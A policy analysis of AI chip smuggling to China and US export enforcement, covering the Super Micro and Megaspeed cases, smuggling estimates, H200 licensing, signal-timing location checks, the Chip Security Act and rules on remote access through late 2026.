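Singapore's police had acted earlier, in February 2025, when they raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three men with fraud. The government had said it was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The charges instead alleged that the men had lied to their suppliers about where the servers would end up. The servers were worth about $390 million, according to Singapore's law minister, and had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Epoch AI's database has two entries for the affair, of $140 million and $250 million,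 and counts them as about 15,600 H100s.

Fraud law is a useful substitute for a missing export law, because most countries punish people who lie to get goods. But fraud law protects the supplier, so if the supplier doesn't ask where the goods will end up, or already knows, nobody has defrauded it.

### Super Micro and Megaspeed

The largest case began in March 2026 with the indictment of three men connected with Super Micro. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York identifies them in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and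 claim to be the final user. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Southeast Asia, and then to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. According to the indictment, the real servers were already gone, and the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They later set up some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who only counts servers and compares labels cannot tell whether they work, just as customs officers could not tell what Kongsberg's controllers could do.

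Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department added a fourth defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his own companies to hide orders placed for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and for customers in China. It also alleges that some of these customers had ties to the Chinese military. The department told reporters that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese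 missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Of the four men charged so far, one has pleaded guilty and one is awaiting trial. Shao, who faces up to 30 years in prison, and Chang are both fugitives and may never appear in court, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan.

Megaspeed had been under suspicion for some time. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported $4.6 billion worth of hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The remaining 50,000 might have been in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Oreskovic (2026) writes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling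 scheme involving Megaspeed* that the December indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

Other large cases have also involved servers rather than loose chips. Federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on suspicion of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

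### Nvidia's defence

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* describes years of similar assurances. But in December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the rules and was strengthening its safeguards. He said in his opening statement, published in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to any company that diverted them.

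Huang also argued that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at its "customer's customer's customer". This fairly describes the Singapore case, in which Dell and Super Micro were intermediaries between Nvidia and the accused. It is less convincing for Megaspeed, because press reports cited by Epoch AI suggest that Megaspeed bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia, and Nvidia's own staff visited its sites. Nvidia eventually stopped supplying Megaspeed, which Huang said had refused to open some boxes.

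Senators also questioned Huang about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom some American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He has acknowledged the relationship. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence he broke the law, according to Scribner (2026) in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*.

*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. If those letters named Megaspeed while Nvidia was still supplying it, Huang's defence would be much weaker. The hearing was also about the government's conduct. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in her opening statement why the government had let Huang put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee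 has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### How many chips reached China?

Some estimates count chips, and others count H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by the number of 8-bit operations it can do per second. An A100 is worth about a third of an H100 on this measure, and a B200 about 2.3, so the 400 chips in the Florida case come to 126 H100-equivalents. As smugglers moved to newer models, the computing power they smuggled grew faster than the number of chips.

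In CNAS's main estimate, published in 2025, researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist concluded that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Press reports on Chinese dealers suggested between 38 and 150 sellers, but sales per seller were much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which together give roughly 120,000 chips. The estimate's range is so wide because multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million.

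Epoch AI also used this method and added a second one, which starts from the places where chips left legal trade. It listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments, other official sources and the press, excluding attempts known to have failed. These allegations covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power.

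Even this "documented" figure is mostly unproven. Epoch AI includes all $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in the total, though the March indictment specifies only $510 million for servers that reached China. In its model, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers got there. It also treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro case as separate companies with separate suppliers. The December indictment alleges that some of the same people obtained servers for Megaspeed, so the total may count some servers twice.

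Everything beyond the list of cases is extrapolation. Epoch AI discounts the allegations for errors and for chips that never arrived, then divides by the share of smuggling it assumes journalists and investigators have noticed, with a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%. No study of chip smuggling supports these numbers, which are based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where about 25% and 33% of offences, respectively, come to light. The calculation gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, while the method based on Chinese sellers gives 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two, giving more weight to the first, to get 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

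The table compares its results with CNAS's estimates for 2024 and a projection for 2025 that Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures. The numbers are the medians Epoch AI reports, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period and unit | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
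| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total through 2025, H100-equivalents | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three rely partly on the same press reports and guesses about Chinese sellers. They differ mainly in the mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200.

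China acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports or domestic production, judging from Epoch AI's statement that the alleged cases equal about a quarter of that amount. If smugglers added 660,000, they supplied about 35% of the total, or about 19% at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad, often legally.

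The low end of the range seems too low for the whole trade. It would be right only if nearly all the allegations were true and journalists and investigators had found almost every scheme, or if many of the allegations were false. The upper end is harder to rule out. The estimate that smuggling supplied hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents is fairly secure, but anyone who quotes "a third" of China's computing power should also quote the range.

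### What BIS has to work with

Congress gave BIS about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025 and raised the amount to $235 million for 2026. The agency had fewer than 600 employees in 2025 to cover every kind of dual-use product. Prosecutors say smugglers moved servers worth more than twice the agency's annual budget to China in a few weeks of 2025.

The number of officers the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stations abroad has risen faster, more than doubling to 25 by mid-2026. For a time a single officer covered both Southeast Asia and Australia, although Singapore and Malaysia were among the main routes for diverted chips. In fiscal year 2025 BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them. If there were still only a dozen officers, each did about 135 checks a year, or more than one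 every two working days, which left little time to switch on the servers in a warehouse and see whether they ran.

The agency says that enforcement became far stronger under the Trump administration, and reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But most of the increase in civil penalties came from one case, in which BIS fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million for selling chip-design products to listed parties in China. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, but without Cadence they would have reached only $13 million. The 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025 also cover much more than chips, including guns sent to Mexico and aircraft parts sent to Venezuela.

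A rise in indictments from 112 to 162 is better evidence that the agency has become busier. Even so, the Super Micro case took a long time to become public. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer well before the indictment. Such delays may be unavoidable when investigators need evidence from several countries, but smugglers can use the time to set up other companies.

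The potential profits are also large. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a caught smuggler loses twice the value of the goods, the earlier deterrence calculation puts the break-even detection rate at 20% to 33%, before the smuggler's expenses. Epoch AI's 25% detection rate falls within that range, but it includes discoveries by journalists, many of which lead to no penalty.

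### Licensing the H200

In January 2026 the government opened a legal route for some of the chips that smugglers had been selling. Under the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, meet both limits, but the B200's TPP is too high.

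The exporter must certify, with supporting data, that several conditions hold:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for the same chip, and production for China will not take factory capacity from chips meant for the United States.
- Total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to American users.
- The sale is not for a military use or user, or for anyone else whom US rules prohibit.
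- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test each shipment in the United States before export, though it may test a sample rather than every chip.

The applicant must also list any remote users who are based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, or whose parent companies are. The rule covers only exports from the United States, so TSMC's chips must first go to America, where Washington takes a share of the sale by charging a 25% tariff. Sales to Chinese companies' data centres abroad still face a presumption of denial.

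Under the volume cap, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 H200s to China if it shipped one million to American users. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so these sales would add up to 500,000 H100-equivalents, three-quarters of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. A government that wants to limit China's total computing power would gain little by replacing smuggled chips with licensed ones on this scale.

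Licensed sales make smuggling less profitable for the chips they cover. Demand on the Chinese grey market seemed to fall after Washington lifted the H20 restriction. But legal H200s carry the tariff, Beijing may limit imports as it did with the H20, and buyers linked to the military cannot get licences. The best customers may also want faster chips. Blackwell chips were already the most sought-after product on the Chinese grey market by mid-2025, and they remain restricted under the rule. The rule will probably reduce smuggling of older chips much more than of new ones.

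The effect on enforcement is mixed. Legal exports pass through American customs, and the exporter must tell officials who is buying the chips and how many, which is more than they know about smuggled shipments. But the laboratory test only confirms that the chips are no better than the exporter claims. The buyer's promises about remote users and military work are much harder to check once the chips are in China. BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 extra licence applications a year, a small addition to the 30,500 it processed in 2025, but each approval could mean thousands more chips to check.

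Licences also make contraband harder to recognise. Before January 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was almost certainly there illegally, so a photograph could be enough to start an investigation. Now investigators would need its serial number and the matching export papers to know whether anyone had broken the law.

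## Checking where exported chips are

A serial number and the matching export papers can show whether a chip is allowed to be in a Chinese data centre, but investigators first have to find the chip. A licence specifies where the exporter may send the chip, but it doesn't show where the chip is a month later. An H100 sold to a data centre in Malaysia runs just as well in Shenzhen. Caro (2026) points out in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia made its fortune without having to know where its products ended up.

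BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, tips and visits by its few officers abroad to find diverted chips. Officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Many in Congress want location verification, a routine check on every advanced chip after delivery.

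### The methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares methods of checking where exported chips are on four criteria. Roughly, a method is verifiable if an outsider can confirm the result, accurate if the result is precise enough to tell a permitted place from a forbidden one, secure if cheating is hard, and repeatable if officials can run the check many times while the chip is in use.

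| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the data centre and examines the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | Someone at the site shows the chips to an inspector on camera | No |
| Inventory tools | Software keeps a list of the equipment an operator has installed | No |
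| Satellite positioning (GPS) | A receiver calculates its position from satellite signals | No |
| Network topology | Software estimates the position from the networks the chip connects to | No |
| Signal timing ("ping") | Trusted servers time how long the chip takes to answer | Yes |

Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, told Tavenner that all five rejected methods fell short on security, and some on verifiability or accuracy as well. CSET published the interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, in October. Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing, but it is easier to fake, as noted in *Location Verification for AI Chips* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another American research group. Satellite signals also barely reach the inside of a large building.

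Physical inspections work only if the inspector does the job properly. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the defendants prepared non-working replicas for a Commerce Department visit. Good inspections also take a lot of labour. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that BIS could accredit private auditors to do some of them, though no accreditation system exists yet.

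### How timing locates a chip

A timing check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It has five steps:

1. A trusted server, whose position is known, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
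4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other servers do the same. Each result puts the chip inside a circle around that server, so it must be where the circles overlap.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so if the answer takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is at most

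*d* = 200 × *t* / 2

An answer within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in neighboring Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds to answer. An answer within 10 milliseconds would rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, but it wouldn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because parts of Sumatra are also within 1,000 km.

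An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem nearer, because the signal would have to travel faster than light. This suits export enforcement because a smuggler with a chip in China wants it to seem closer to the server in Singapore, while an honest owner in Malaysia has no reason to delay the answer.

The argument assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip, since otherwise something else could answer in its place. It also assumes that nobody can predict the random number and prepare the answer in advance. Finally, the operator must use the right speed limit. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious operator would draw the circle at 1,500 km, which is still well short of Hainan. Even so, a smuggler with enough money and skill might be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

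In practice the circles are bigger than they need to be, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so timing cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Timing works well for countries far from China and less well near the border. Hanoi, for example, is about 130 km from Chinese territory, so a server in the city would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip there had not crossed the border.

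### What it would cost

CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare timing with physical inspections. For each scenario, they modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Timing detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

An example with invented numbers shows why timing tends to find more diverted chips per dollar than inspections do. Suppose 1,000 foreign data centres have bought 1,000 chips each, and 20 of them have sent all their chips to China. If a visit costs $10,000, then visiting 100 randomly chosen sites costs $1 million and finds two of those 20 on average, or 2,000 missing chips, which is two chips per $1,000. A timing system that costs $5 million a year and detects 60% of the 20,000 diverted chips finds 2.4 per $1,000. If the number of data centres doubles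 and the share diverting chips stays the same, inspections still find two per $1,000, but the timing system finds 4.8, because its servers cost about the same however many chips they check.

Inspections do better in the original example if smugglers learn to evade the timing system and it notices only 40% of diverted chips, because it then finds only 1.6 per $1,000. CSET's result therefore shows only that timing did at least as well as inspections across the range of assumptions its researchers chose, which is reassuring if that range was wide enough. Running more scenarios cannot make up for missing facts about smuggling, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert and nobody has yet tested a timing system against smugglers who were trying to beat it. The simulation also compares the two methods only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the cheaper one is worth its cost.

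CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial." It concludes that location checks would help by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise said it was impossible to know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

In the earlier deterrence example, officials noticed half of all diversions and punished 12.5%. If location checks raised the share they notice to 80%, they would punish 20%, which is above the 17% at which the smuggler starts to lose money. But if BIS settles for half the maximum penalty, smuggling stays profitable until officials punish 29% of diversions, and they would punish only 25% even if they noticed every one. Location checks help with the first step of enforcement and, to a lesser extent, the second, but they don't bring a broker in Shenzhen within reach of an American court.

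CSET also recommends that one body keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Otherwise a chip's latest owner, who might be the smuggler, would be responsible for reporting it missing. A certified third party would run the servers, since Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it had to report its own customers. Companies could use any method that met the four criteria during a trial period, after which BIS could decide whether to prescribe one.

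### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill to require location checks on advanced chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A month later CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip was not in China. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) calls the bill a practical solution and mentions that developers have already demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100s.

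Chipmakers opposed the bill. Before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it, industry groups asked the committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and order a technical review first, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

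Nvidia seems to have thought otherwise in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's later conduct supports it.

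Nvidia introduced an optional program called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. The program uses signal delays and operating data from servers to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with the program to become official partners. On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require the program for all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips, as Megaspeed did) outside the United States. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Nvidia says the program is free and will "help combat the complex issue of possible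 smuggling and diversion".

Fleet Intelligence is still limited. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start or what happens to a company that refuses. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports the program relies on work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, which leaves out the H100s and H200s in many of the smuggling cases.

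Nvidia's more serious objection is that foreign customers may not trust a chip that communicates with a server they don't control. They may suspect that the US government could use the same connection to spy on them or switch the chip off. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and not reveal what the chip was computing. It adds that operators already collect much more detailed data, such as each chip's temperature and power consumption.

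This addresses the worry about spying better than the worry about trust. A customer in the Gulf or in Malaysia has to trust what an American company says the software does. The system also creates security risks, because any added software can contain flaws, and a register showing where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. Having an independent body run the servers, as CSET proposes, would reduce the worry about trust, but the register would still need protection.

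Beijing has made use of these suspicions. At the end of July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged hidden functions in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. China then discouraged purchases of the H20, but it also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to say how many sales Nvidia lost because of the suspicion. The effect on H200 sales is also hard to determine. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, but that account doesn't connect the delay with tracking. Nvidia's argument is stronger for buyers in other countries, who have no policy of replacing American chips but might start to want one.

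### What the bill would require

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law as part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which also includes the MATCH Act and a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China. On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass the package within days.

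The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The department chooses the mechanism, which may be software, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site. The mechanism must allow reliable detection of diversion only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. This is less demanding than the requirement in *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026), which describes the bill as embedding tracking technology in chips.

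Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a dishonest owner would have time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case support this objection. Rehman also thinks the one-year deadline is too long. Under any deadline, the wording would do little about chips already smuggled into China, because the duty applies when someone exports or transfers a chip. Much depends on the Commerce Department, which could satisfy the March version with either a strict timing system or an annual audit announced in advance.

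### Who is using the chip

A location check cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would respond to the server equally fast in both cases.

The article goes too far in treating this as a reason to reject tracking, because a check that finds chips missing from Singapore is useful even if it reveals nothing about the ones still there. But better location checks would make smuggling riskier without affecting customers who rent chips in a permitted country, so some buyers would probably switch from smuggling to renting. To police renters, officials need the data centre's customer records, which may list only a company that rents the chips on behalf of somebody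 else.

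## Foreign subsidiaries, overseas data centres and rented computing, 2023–2026

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without importing them. It can have a subsidiary in a third country buy the chips, pay another firm there to build and run a data centre for it, or rent time on a cloud company's chips. In November 2023 BIS restricted purchases by subsidiaries, but it left the other two routes largely open until 19 November 2026. For three years, a Chinese company could therefore often use Nvidia's best chips legally in Malaysia or Indonesia.

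### Why renting was legal

US export rules cover goods, software and technology, but a customer who logs in to a data centre in Malaysia receives only the results of its own calculations. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was outside these rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The customer could even run a controlled program on the operator's server, as long as it could not download the program and received no licence key or controlled technology. BIS left these opinions in place when it restricted AI chips in October 2022.

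The table shows when each route needed an American licence in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore. It excludes other controls, such as those on weapons work.

| Route | Before 17 November 2023 | From then until 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys chips | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| A non-Chinese firm builds a data centre for a Chinese customer | No licence | Generally no licence | Licence to bring in chips, unless the firm is American; licence to provide the customer with more than 12 million TPP |
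| A Chinese customer rents time on existing chips | No licence | Generally no licence | Licence above 12 million TPP |

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and the engineers used them to train a model on the data they had brought. That November the newspaper reported that an Indonesian telecommunications company had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips, for roughly $100 million, for a data centre that would serve INF Tech, a company in Shanghai.

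The largest allegation concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the smuggling investigation. It allegedly funnelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The value of the shipments does not show how much of the business was illegal, because letting a Chinese customer use a chip in Malaysia could be legal, while moving the same chip to China without a licence was a crime.

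### The headquarters test of 2023

Until late 2023 a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy an H100 on the same terms as any other firm in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this on 17 November. Since then, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

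The test depends on the company at the top of the ownership chain. If a Shanghai firm owns a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns a buyer in Singapore, the buyer needs a licence. But if three Chinese investors own the Singapore buyer in their own names and run it from Singapore, it has no Chinese parent company and the test does not apply. The test also does not cover a Malaysian operator that buys chips itself and rents all of them to the Shanghai firm.

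The seller has to find out who ultimately owns the buyer, often from documents that the buyer provides. A false statement about ownership is harder to detect than a false delivery address, because a visit to the data centre cannot expose it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to limit how many advanced chips almost every country could have. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement and divided countries into three tiers. It also placed export controls on some model weights.

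| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | No national cap for companies based there |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Singapore, Malaysia, India, Poland and Israel | A basic cap of 790 million TPP per country for 2025–27, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Presumption of denial |

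Buyers in the middle tier had ways to get chips outside the cap. A company could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without the order counting towards its country's cap. It had to certify that it met the conditions, and the seller had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. Operators could also apply for much larger allowances as trusted data centres. BIS told them to expect requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and the physical and digital security of the chips. American cloud companies that wanted this status worldwide had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

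Allies in the middle tier objected to ranking below other allies. The tier included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, although goods move freely within the EU's single market. The European Commission argued that selling chips to Europe was in America's interest and posed no security risk. Nvidia and Oracle warned that the caps would cost American companies sales and encourage other countries to buy Chinese technology. Huawei could barely supply customers in China in 2025, so few foreign buyers could have switched to its chips quickly, but three years of caps would have given them a reason to switch.

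The caps would have made remote access somewhat easier to police, because officials can count the chips entering a country more easily than they can identify everyone who uses them. Megaspeed's imports alone were far larger than the basic allowance for any middle-tier country. But a cap does not stop a Chinese customer from renting chips that were imported under it, and it also limits everyone else in the country.

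Companies had 120 days to prepare. In May 2025, shortly before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months.

### The suspended rule on affiliates

BIS wrote the affiliates rule of September 2025 to stop firms on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. It extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms, directly or indirectly. The rule added these firms' stakes together (Federal Register, 2025), so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another was restricted. It would fall below the threshold if the second firm sold a 10% stake in the company to an outsider.

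The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule after six weeks, on 10 November 2025, as part of the truce with China. The rule was due to take effect again automatically a year later, but BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, a move that DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects with the truce. China's commerce ministry also extended one of its own suspensions for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). That suspension allows Chinese exporters to apply to sell dual-use goods to 16 American organisations.

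The suspension lets a listed Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore buy goods without a licence if they would need one only because of the parent's listing, such as ordinary computers and factory parts. The subsidiary still needs a licence to buy an H100, because the headquarters test continues to apply to advanced chips. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would spare it 245 licence applications, less than 1% of its annual total. That seems low for a rule that would have covered the subsidiaries of every listed firm. One explanation is that most sellers would drop such a customer rather than apply for a licence they expected BIS to refuse.

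### The guidance of 31 May 2026

When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it moved the headquarters test for the most advanced chips from a separate paragraph into the new worldwide licence requirement. It then stopped enforcing that requirement without formally repealing it, so exporters could reasonably ask whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still needed a licence.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters test still applied, since it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed. According to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, the confusion may have led some companies to break the law by accident. The guidance also pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which may mean that BIS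 expects them to review past sales.

The confusion will also make some cases harder to prosecute, because a seller who supplied a Chinese subsidiary between May 2025 and May 2026 can say it misunderstood the rules and did not break them wilfully. That defence would not help anyone who had disguised the buyer.

BIS added that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice, if they otherwise followed the rules. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had not defined the term or said when it would give further guidance. An operator in Malaysia with Chinese customers could therefore keep using its chips, but could not be sure how long this would be allowed.

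### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and, for the first time, restricted large-scale renting of computing by Chinese companies. The restriction applies to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country the 2023 test covers.

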